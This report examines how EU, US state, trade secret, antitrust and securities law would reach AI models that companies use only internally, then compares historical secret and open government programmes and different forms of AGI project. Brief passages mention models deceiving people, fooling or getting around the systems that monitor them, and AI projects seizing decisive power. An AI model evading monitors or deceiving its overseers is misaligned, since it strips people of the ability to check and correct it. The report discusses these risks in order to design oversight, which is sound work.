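The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A coding agent, for example, is a system, and the trained network that powers it is a model. A company puts a system "into service" when it supplies that system for first use in the EU, even if the company is the only user. The rules for models, however, refer to placing a model on the market, and a company that keeps its model to itself does not seem to do that.

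Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act. Under the recital, a model should count as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Employees rarely use a model without tools and other software, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models in internal use.

But their paper does not discuss an exception later in the same recital. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might argue that research on its next model is such a process, because its current products don't depend on that research. A regulator could reply that an AI company cannot stay in business without it. The company might also avoid the question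 by letting only staff outside the EU use the model.

The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this exemption narrowly, as protecting a model built to study how deception arises, for example, but not one that helps develop a commercial product. A second exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, and they think it ends once employees start using the system in their work.

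The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI about tests in which their AI agents broke into outside systems, and that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such tests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month. The companies have a better case for calling a security test research than for calling the daily use of a model to write their code research, so a ruling that the tests are exempt would not necessarily exempt all internal use.

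If the Act applies, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 calculations in training, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission could therefore learn about a model before the company had finished it. Companies that have signed the Act's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

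A company must submit the detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. Under the Code, this report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, which is what an outsider would want to know. Kwon and Casper expect that for a purely internal model, officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework. They might also get the detailed report if the Commission treated internal use as placing the model on the market.

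The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. A fine that large gives a company a strong reason to comply when its duty is clear and to dispute the duty when it is unclear.

### Trade secrets and the employees who know them

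American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unreleased model can meet both conditions, so the company can sue an employee who takes its methods to a competitor.

This protection does not override a legal duty to report, but it influences how lawmakers write that duty, because forcing a company to publish a secret could destroy its value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it publishes trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. The three state laws avoid most of this problem by keeping the summaries confidential and letting companies redact what they publish. In California, a company must describe each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

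A 2016 federal law also lets employees reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect employees who are alarmed by something legal. Under SB 53, employees who work on the risk of critical incidents may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and must update them monthly on the investigation.

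This gives them some of what the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted, but it does not protect a disclosure to a newspaper. It also excludes most of the engineers who might know about a secret model, although California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who revealed that the chief executive was using the model to plan a political campaign, if this broke no law and threatened no catastrophe. Illinois has similar provisions, while the RAISE Act has none. Kwon and Casper consider such protections essential because employees may be the only reliable source of evidence that a company has broken the rules.

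### Whether a company may refuse to sell

In the United States, a company may usually choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that it is not unlawful in itself to have monopoly power and charge monopoly prices, and that companies rarely have a duty to help their rivals. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales to harm a competitor, without a legitimate business reason.

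An AI company that had never sold its best model would be in a strong position under these cases. A company that had sold every earlier model to a rival and then refused to sell the next one at any price would be closer to the defendant in *Aspen Skiing*, though it could cite the danger of misuse or a shortage of chips as its reason. A plaintiff would also have to show monopoly power, which would be difficult while Anthropic and OpenAI have models of similar quality.

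European courts are more willing to order a dominant company to deal with others, but traditionally only if its product is indispensable to them and the refusal would eliminate competition without good reason. In a 2025 case about Google's software for cars, the EU's highest court relaxed the indispensability requirement for platforms that their owners designed for outside developers to use. In both Europe and America, then, a company that stops sharing takes a greater legal risk than one that never shared, which may slightly encourage secrecy from the start.

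Competition authorities can also require companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to answer questions about their partnerships. It could send similar orders about unreleased models, but only if it thought to ask about them. An antitrust case can also take years, as the government's seven-year suit against AT&T did.

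### What shareholders must hear

Anthropic has been a listed company for just over two weeks. American securities law does not require listed companies to announce everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over a company's silence only if it makes another statement misleading. Anthropic would take a serious legal risk if it told investors that its best model was the one on sale while it used a far better one internally, but if it made no comparison, it might have nothing to correct.

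The company's periodic reports must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. If it moved a third of its chips from serving customers to research, it would probably have to explain the change, but it could say that it was investing more in research without describing the model. It would have to disclose more if it wanted to sell new shares, because investors can more easily sue over omissions from share-sale documents. Keeping a model secret for long would therefore be legally awkward, as well as hard to finance, for a company that depends on regular share sales.

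Securities law could require a company to disclose a theft that SB 53 would not. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the US attorney general grants a delay for national security or public safety. If spies copied Anthropic's best model without hurting anyone, the theft might not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, but investors would very likely consider it material.

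Anthropic's staff may not buy its shares because they know about an unannounced breakthrough. But an AI company could usually bet against software firms legally based on what it knows about its own model, because insider trading generally involves a breach of duty to the source of the information or to the shareholders of the company whose shares are traded. The bet would break insider trading rules if it relied on secrets that customers had entrusted to the AI company.

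### Objections to telling more

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, list what companies should reveal and try to answer companies' reasonable objections to fuller disclosure. They would ask how an internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to it, and how many employees have access. They would also ask how long the model works without human direction, how much of its work on training new models an expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to fool the systems that monitor it.

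Rivals could learn a lot from the answers. A sudden shift of chips to internal use might reveal a breakthrough and push competitors to shift their own chips. A description of the company's safeguards could help a thief or a misbehaving model get around them. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies publish only broad summaries and give the details to regulators or outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. Companies could also delay publication. These measures address most of the worry about copying, although every additional person who knows the details might leak them and spies target government databases.

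The cost of reporting is a weaker objection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report test results at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and note that companies already publish similar results for models they release. Outside scrutiny can also help a company find weaknesses. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new ones.

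Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it learns, but they argue that companies benefit from finding problems early. That may be true of a fault in a monitoring system, but a company using a model to gain lasting power would not want the problem corrected. Voluntary disclosure works least well with such a company, so someone must be able to compel it to answer and check what it says.

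Kwon and Casper discuss several ways to make companies disclose unreleased models. Lawmakers could require reports once a model does important work for the company, whatever the company calls it, or once it has used a set amount of computing power. The second test is easier to verify but would miss a dangerous model that uses less. Lawmakers could also scale fines to revenue, make executives personally liable for lies about internal models, or stop a company from releasing products until it complies. Regulators would still have to discover a violation before imposing any of these penalties.

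Audits could help with that. An analysis for a California Assembly committee shows that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them every year, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators later removed the requirement. A later Assembly analysis lists TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, among the groups that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The groups may not have objected to audits in particular, and the analysis noted that some of them might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Less than a year after California dropped the audit requirement, Illinois adopted one that starts two years earlier than California's would have.

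In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that state regulators share the reports they are already due to receive, using a secure system that financial regulators already have. States could then notice if a company told them different things, but they would still be comparing the company's own accounts.

### The hypothetical case

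The table assumes that the company is listed in the United States, earns more than $500 million a year and uses the model in all the places named.

| Law | What the company must reveal | Who learns it, and when | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | No |
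| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company's identity and main owners; a similar risk summary | Department of Financial Services, on registration and normally every three months | The company's name, but not the summary |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | A similar registration and risk summary; from 2028, its records to an auditor | State emergency agency, normally every three months; auditor every year | A redacted audit report |
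| State rules on incidents | Dangerous deception by the model, or serious harm | State agencies, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two | Only in anonymous annual totals |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | If the Act applies, the model's existence, the company's safety framework and serious incidents | European Commission, within two weeks for the model's existence | Mostly no |
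| Securities law | Material effects on its results, and facts needed to keep its other statements from misleading | Investors, mainly in periodic reports | Yes, but perhaps without any mention of the model |
| Competition law | Nothing, unless an authority asks | The authority, by the date it sets | Usually no |
| Trade secret law | Nothing | Nobody | No |

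## How past government programmes were overseen

Public ownership alone does not determine how open an AI programme will be. A company can lawfully tell the public almost nothing about a model that it keeps for its own staff. Some people who find this alarming want the government to build the most advanced AI instead, because a legislature controls the government's money and voters can replace its leaders. They sometimes call for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. But most members of Congress did not know that they were paying for a bomb, so they could not oversee the work. Governments have also kept a mathematical discovery secret for 24 years, though they published the human genome almost as fast as their laboratories could read it.

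### Who in Congress knew about the bomb

President Franklin Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project in March 1942, in a short note that also asked for "absolute secrecy". The historian Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat this as an order to hide even the fact that they had a secret. They feared Congress as well as Germany. The Germans probably couldn't stop the project if they found out, but Congress could cut off the money or force a public debate.

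For almost two years the War Department paid for the atomic bomb project with money that Congress had voted for broader purposes, mainly army engineering and a fund called "expediting production". By 1944 it needed more, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, briefed seven of the 531 members of Congress: three House leaders in February and four senators in June. Pry (2010) names the seven, who came from both parties, in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*.

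The House leaders learned what the weapon might do, what it would cost and when it might be ready. They agreed to help hide the money. The War Department would tell the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, where in the budget it had put its requests, and the leaders would ask a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those requests. Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, searched the records of both chambers' debates and found that nobody had asked about the money.

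The project could not have gone ahead without the money these leaders secured, and Pry argues on this basis that historians underrate Congress's part. But the leaders' main job was to get the funding requests approved and discourage questions, so they consented to the spending without doing much to check how the army used the money.

Many other legislators knew that the army was hiding something. In February 1945 Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, told him in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) that Congress was growing restless. The project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress heard rumours of waste from their constituents. Two weeks before the memorandum, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in a closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion and was vital to winning the war. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did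 not object.

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who looked for waste at military sites, was harder to satisfy. He had heard that a barrel of the new substance could destroy Berlin, and he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough list of the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy the congressman "for the time being".

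Edmondson writes that Engel and a few colleagues finally toured the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Roosevelt died in April 1945. A stubborn legislator with influence over the budget could therefore get some access, but by then the project had spent more than half of its eventual $2.2 billion.

Secrecy helped the Manhattan Project move quickly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the project's director, General Leslie Groves, could put hundreds of millions of dollars into untested processes without worrying about ordinary politics. In peacetime, a legislator whose district had lost its farmland to one of the project's plants would have asked whether the process worked, and Groves could not have promised that it did.

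### The senator who became president

Harry Truman came close to uncovering the project two years before he took charge of it. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in defence spending. OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a biography from the US Energy Department's information office, says that in June 1943 the committee began asking about land the government was buying near Pasco, Washington. The army planned to make plutonium there. Groves had Stimson ask Truman to stop, and Truman agreed without learning what the site was for. Patterson recalled that the committee later decided to visit the site and the War Department refused.

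Truman trusted Stimson, and the country was at war, so his decision was understandable. But his committee had been set up to investigate this kind of spending, and it dropped its largest case because Stimson, a respected official, assured him that there was a good reason.

Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the bomb when Truman became vice president in January 1945. Truman received his first full briefing on April 25, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death made him president. It lasted at most 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Groves and Stimson presented a 23-page report on the project and a three-page memo on what the weapon might mean for civilisation. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers.

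Unlike most scholars, Wellerstein argues that Truman still misunderstood the plan in July. Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one", and he may not have realised that the army would drop two bombs within days of each other. If Wellerstein is right, the only elected official with authority over the bomb did not know how his subordinates meant to use it.

The project had also outlived its original purpose. It began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had surrendered before the Americans tested theirs in July 1945. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* describes how the project's leaders were by then fixed on using the bomb to shock Japan into ending the war. Congress had no chance to consider whether this new purpose justified the project.

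The physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition against using the atomic bomb, but it had to go through official channels and did not reach President Truman in time. Edward Teller, another physicist, told Szilard that he did not feel entitled to object to how the army used the weapon. He felt entitled only to argue for lifting the secrecy about the broad issues, so that the public could understand them.

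### What Soviet spies learned

The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress much better than from the Soviet Union. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, Shapin (2021) repeats Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon, or about 1,200 of the 120,000 people Patterson counted. Those who knew included the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who both spied for the Soviet Union, mainly out of political conviction.

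*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that these spies and others handed over about 10,000 pages of material. The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies, which gave its scientists confidence that it was genuine. They copied it for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a terrible new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because he already knew about it.

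The Manhattan Project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about catching spies. Groves worried that Congress would cut off funding or subject him to a hostile investigation after the war. He later told Congress that his security system had been designed mainly to prevent indiscretions, not to find disloyal people. Security also failed because the FBI and army intelligence shared the job and disliked each other, and because the project needed brilliant physicists too badly to reject everyone with communist sympathies.

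Telling more legislators would have carried some risk. Rayburn recalled catching a member who knew about the bomb talking to a reporter, and persuading the reporter not to publish what he had just heard. But a legislator could at worst have revealed that the project existed and roughly what it was for, while Fuchs and Hall could explain how the bomb worked. A government can tell legislators what a project costs, what it is for and who controls it without giving them information that would help a rival build it.

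The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The historian David Holloway estimates that without spies, Soviet scientists would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Michael Gordin, another historian, points out that the scientists spent so much effort checking the stolen data that it may have saved them little time. On these accounts, even perfect security would have extended the monopoly by no more than two or three years.

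### How Congress took control

Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the Manhattan Project. Supporters of publication thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. A single official account would also show tens of thousands of former employees what they could talk about. The public had bought more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Soviet engineers also used the report as a checklist of the problems they had to solve.

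In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a bill to give a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. At a hearing, a congressman asked Groves whether the bill would leave Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", and Groves said it would. According to Atomic Archive, many of the project's scientists also complained about the bill. The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, which held its own hearings and wrote a different bill.

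In 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved atomic energy from the army to a commission of five civilians, as FAS's *Security Classification of Information* explains. The Act also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". These 18 legislators had a legal right to information, a staff and a say over the budget, whereas the seven legislators informed in 1944 had learned only what Stimson chose to tell them.

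The same Act shut out nearly everyone else. It defined all data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power as "Restricted Data", no matter who had discovered it. A university physicist who worked out something about bomb design without government help might therefore hold a state secret, an idea later called "born secret". Anyone who passed on such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Although the committee could see what the commission was doing, voters had little way to judge whether the committee was doing its job.

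The committee's members also shared the commission's aims. In December 1945, McMahon had urged the navy to start planning for atomic war at sea without waiting for the results of a test. Members with such aims would notice if the commission built bombs too slowly, but were less likely to ask whether it was building too many. They also had trouble judging technical advice. *To the Grave*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that after the first Soviet test they met in secret and debated whether they could ever trust the physicists who agreed that it had happened. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after years of complaints that it did more to promote nuclear energy than to supervise it.

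In late 1949 the government was secretly debating whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. The public learned of the debate by accident, when Edwin Johnson, a senator on the Joint Committee, mentioned it on television. In Wellerstein's view, the leak determined the debate's outcome. Truman announced in January 1950 that the work would go ahead. Officials could cite the episode as a reason to tell legislators less, but without the leak the public would have heard of the decision only after Truman had made it.

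### A British discovery that others made again

The British government kept a much smaller secret for much longer. GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications and protects Britain's own, had to solve an old problem with codes. The sender and the recipient needed the same secret key, so somebody had to deliver it safely beforehand. For 100 people to write to one another in private, they needed 4,950 keys, one for each pair.

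In 1969 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, had an idea for encrypting messages without the sender and recipient first sharing a secret key. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* traces the idea to a wartime Bell Labs paper about disguising telephone calls with noise. If the person receiving a call adds the noise, only that person can subtract it, and the caller needs no secret. Ellis reasoned that mathematics might do the same for written messages. Each person would have a public key, which anyone could use to lock a message, and a private key, which would be the only way to unlock it.

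His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. In a version with tiny numbers, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient has a private exponent, 7, and so multiplies seven 31s together and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper could calculate the 7 only by first splitting 33 into 3 and 11, which is easy for 33 but extremely hard for a number with hundreds of digits.

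Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in California were working on the same problem without knowing what GCHQ had done. They published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published what was essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ did not disclose its own work until December 1997, as the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes.

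Keeping Cocks's discovery secret therefore gave Britain and its closest allies exclusive knowledge of the method for about four years. During that time GCHQ kept hostile governments from using it. Because GCHQ intercepts other people's messages, it had an obvious reason not to spread a way of hiding them. But GCHQ itself made little use of the method, and at the end of 1977 was still only considering possible applications. After that, anyone could read about the mathematics in a journal, so for the next 20 years the secrecy mainly concealed the fact that GCHQ had discovered it first.

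Secrecy also limited what GCHQ saw in its own discovery. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that its staff did not see how the method could solve the problem of managing keys for businesses and private citizens, because they were thinking about how to protect an army. They also missed digital signatures, in which someone uses a private key to mark a document and anybody can check the mark with the public key. The academics thought of both, and their work now protects most traffic on the internet. Britain got no patents and, until 1997, no credit. The academics rediscovered the method so soon that the public lost only a few years, at a time when few people had a computer to use it on.

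This history depends largely on documents that GCHQ chose to release. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes six papers written between 1970 and 1987. It reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, though he had more reason than most to challenge it.

Parliament could have done little to oversee any of this. It did not give GCHQ a basis in law, or create a committee to examine its work, until 1994, 21 years after Cocks's discovery. According to Pessimists Archive, GCHQ was pressing ministers in the mid-1990s to outlaw public-key encryption unless the government held everyone's private keys. Opponents of the proposal did not know that GCHQ had been thinking about the technology for longer than anyone else.

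The bomb was easier to protect from rediscovery because a country needed uranium and enormous factories as well as the knowledge to build one. Rediscovering Cocks's method took only a few good mathematicians interested in the same problem, so GCHQ could have lost its lead even if it had kept every document safe.

### The public genome and the private one

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read all three billion letters of human DNA. Governments and charities paid for it, and the American agencies involved openly asked Congress for their share each year. In 1996 the leading laboratories agreed to put new DNA sequences online within 24 hours of assembling them. They wanted to stop anyone, including one another, from hoarding the data or rushing to patent it. Public funding alone did not lead to this, since scientists with public grants usually keep their data until they publish a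 paper.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would read the human genome in three years and sell access to it. The next month, Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public genome project in the United States, both testified at a public hearing of a House subcommittee, where legislators could question them together. Anyone who doubted the public project's progress could also download its results.

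Celera could also download the public laboratories' data, and it combined this data with its own. The public laboratories could not do the same with Celera's data, so their openness helped a competitor that gave them little in return. But competition also led them to bring their planned finish forward from 2005 to 2003. Both sides announced a draft in June 2000 and published their results in February 2001.

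Celera controlled access to the data on genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use this data free for non-commercial research, but could not pass it on. Companies had to negotiate a licence, and large drug companies reportedly paid millions of dollars a year. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and the project had sequenced them all by 2003.

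In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams used this arrangement to measure how the restrictions affected later research. She compared the 1,682 genes that were available only from Celera in 2001 with 2,851 genes that the public project had read that year. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers from 2001 to 2009 that linked it to a human trait or disease, and checked whether anyone had used it in a diagnostic test.

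| | Celera's genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Some of this difference may have nothing to do with Celera. The public laboratories had first sequenced some genes they already knew were medically important, which would have attracted more research anyway. Williams therefore accounted for each gene's location and how much scientists had already written about it. She also followed the same genes over time to see whether research increased when the restrictions ended. Across these tests, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

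The restrictions lasted two years at most, and academics could see the data throughout, yet Celera's genes had not caught up with the public genes by 2009. A short head start seems to have been enough to draw researchers to the public genes, and later researchers built on that work. An owner can therefore hold back a field long after its monopoly ends, even if it lets most people use what it has.

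Williams measured how much research was lost compared with a world in which those 1,682 genes had been free from the start, which doesn't show whether the public was worse off because Celera existed. If competition brought the whole genome forward by two years, the benefit of having every other gene sooner could easily outweigh the loss on Celera's.

Fear of rivals encouraged secrecy in the bomb programme, which aimed to stay ahead, and publication in the genome programme, which aimed to prevent anyone from owning the result. Groves hid his work because a bomb would be worth less to the United States if an enemy had one too. The genome laboratories succeeded if other people used their results, and Celera could no longer sell a gene on its own terms once they had published it. No classification law prevented the genome scientists from publishing, whereas such a law kept details of the bomb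 secret long after the Soviet Union had its own.

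## Private, government-led and mixed development compared

Government projects can be secret, like the one that built the atomic bomb, or open, like the Human Genome Project, so we learn very little from knowing whether a company or a government builds the most advanced AI. It matters more who outside the project can see the work, who can stop it, whom outsiders can punish or remove, whether a rival limits the project, and how widely the gains and influence spread.

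Several companies now compete under fairly light regulation, and one of them could pull far ahead of the rest. A government could instead run a national project, or several governments could build AI together. People who favour an international project often have CERN or Intelsat in mind. CERN is the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators that the smaller ones could not afford alone. Intelsat was a consortium of states that built a worldwide satellite network and gave each member votes roughly in proportion to its investment and use. In a public-private partnership, companies and one or more governments share the costs and the control. Any of these becomes a centralised project if it is the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI in a country or alliance.

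The table shows what each form would probably offer without special safeguards.

| Form | Who outside can see the work | Who can stop it | Whom they can punish or remove | Does a rival limit it? | Who gains, and who has influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Regulators, in part; customers, after release | The host government | The companies and their directors | Yes | Customers gain from competition; founders and big investors hold most votes |
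| One private company | Regulators, in part | The host government, while it is still stronger | The company and its directors | Only foreign projects | Mainly the owners |
| National project | Chosen officials and legislators | The head of government; the legislature, through the budget | Elected leaders, at the next election | Only foreign projects | One country's citizens, if its democracy holds |
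| International project, CERN model | Member governments and their scientists | The members together | The managers | Only projects outside it | The members' citizens |
| International project, Intelsat model | Member governments | The biggest investors | The managers | Only projects outside it | Members, in proportion to investment |
| Public-private partnership | The participating governments and companies | The leading government; others can leave | Directors and elected leaders | Only if others may still compete | Investors and the participating countries |

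### Competitors as a check

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western AGI project with several. They tentatively conclude that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power. They are more certain that nobody should be very confident that a single project would be better.

A company with a model as good as its competitor's has the expertise to notice problems with the competitor's AI, and a commercial reason to tell people. It also pushes the competitor to sell its best models, since customers would otherwise leave. A single project would face neither pressure. The government could order the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or to publish its assessments of risk. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that these rules would be a matter of policy, whereas companies have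 to compete to survive. A project that had become powerful enough could ignore the rules. A single project would also be closer to the government, since a president has time to work closely with one project but not with five.

The best argument for merging the projects is that a developer with nobody close behind has time to be careful. Merging might also lengthen America's lead over China by pooling the companies' chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is 36 months from AGI and the leading American company is 30. If a merger cut the American time to 24 months, the lead would grow from six months to 12, and the project could use the extra six months for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects and finish in 28 months, which would cut the lead to four months. Hadshar and Davidson add that a merged project might be slower because of bureaucracy, and that politicians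 who had created it to beat China would find it hard to pause it.

It is just as uncertain which approach would be more secure. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but thieves would try harder to break in and might start earlier. Governments could also help several companies protect themselves.

Competition restrains AI companies while they are roughly level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in October 2026. It does much more to limit what a company can do with its lead than to inform the public, because both companies could keep stronger models in-house than the ones they sold. It would also protect people less if every company needed permission from the same officials to release a model.

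### Who could stop a company, and who could stop a state

A government can inspect a private company, break it up or send in the police, but no stronger institution has power over a national project. Legislators, courts and voters can restrain such a project only if they know what it is doing, and foreign states may have to threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to do so.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved so fast that the first developer gained a decisive strategic advantage and became, in effect, a world government. A company is the least likely developer to get that far, because its own government would probably take control first. Forethought still thinks the possibility of such an advantage is a reason to prefer a government-led project. In a company, the chief executive or the board would decide whom the AI obeys when its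 instructions are unclear, and corporate governance was not designed to restrain political power. A chief executive might outwit the directors or ignore them. If the government did step in, it would do so in a hurry and probably without its allies.

The argument depends on two probabilities that favour different projects: the chance that a project gains this kind of power, and the chance that it becomes an autocracy if it does. Suppose these are 5% and 90% for a company, and 20% and 40% for a national project. The overall risk of autocracy is then 4.5% with the company and 8% with the national project. If the company's chance of gaining power were 10%, its overall risk would be 9%, making it the more dangerous choice. Nobody knows the real figures, so a reader who trusts the state to intervene in time can accept Forethought's view of companies and still prefer a private project.

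Forethought proposes a coalition of democracies to guard against a national autocracy, because the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. It prefers this to a project open to all countries, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept an open project. It also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. But this comparison counts the people who have a vote and doesn't measure how well their votes restrain whoever gives the AI its orders.

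The coalition's rules would be temporary, and its members would renegotiate them once they understood the technology better. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country with advanced AI might be able to create huge numbers of digital citizens and claim votes for them. The shares would be weighted so that small countries did not have far more power per person than large ones. Countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. They would need those promises because a coalition that controlled the whole supply of chips would be harder to stop than any one country. Forethought says this arrangement becomes more desirable if a world government is a serious possibility, but does not present it as its overall recommendation.

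### What allies would get for their money

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies, and ranks it against a private project and an American national one on seven qualities. The partnership ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostility between states, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The national project ranks first on security, and the private project ranks first on feasibility, on which the partnership ranks last. These are one researcher's judgements, and a ranking does not show how far apart the options are. Feasibility also matters in a different way from the other qualities, because the partnership has to be set up before it can provide any of them.

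The best reason to include allies is that the project would have to share information with them. Before they paid, they would want to know when a large training run would begin, how much computing power it would use and what the tests had shown. A president who wanted to use the AI for a surprise attack would have to hide the plan from several governments or persuade them to join. Some of this information could also reassure China without helping it copy the system.

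Allies would have much less power to block decisions. Belfield expects the United States to have the final say, as it does in the F-35 fighter programme, where allies received access according to how much money they contributed. Allies could complain or leave. Leaving would be a serious threat early on, because the supply of advanced chips depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but a weaker one once the chips and the finished model were in American data centres. Belfield's separate proposal about chips describes a technical remedy, in which a training run could start only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. Allies could then veto the training of the next model, but not how the United States used the current one.

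Belfield's plan would also eventually remove competitors. If the partnership went well, the remaining private and national projects could join it, and manufacturers might sell the best chips only to the partnership. Hadshar and Davidson's objection to a single project would then apply to the partnership too.

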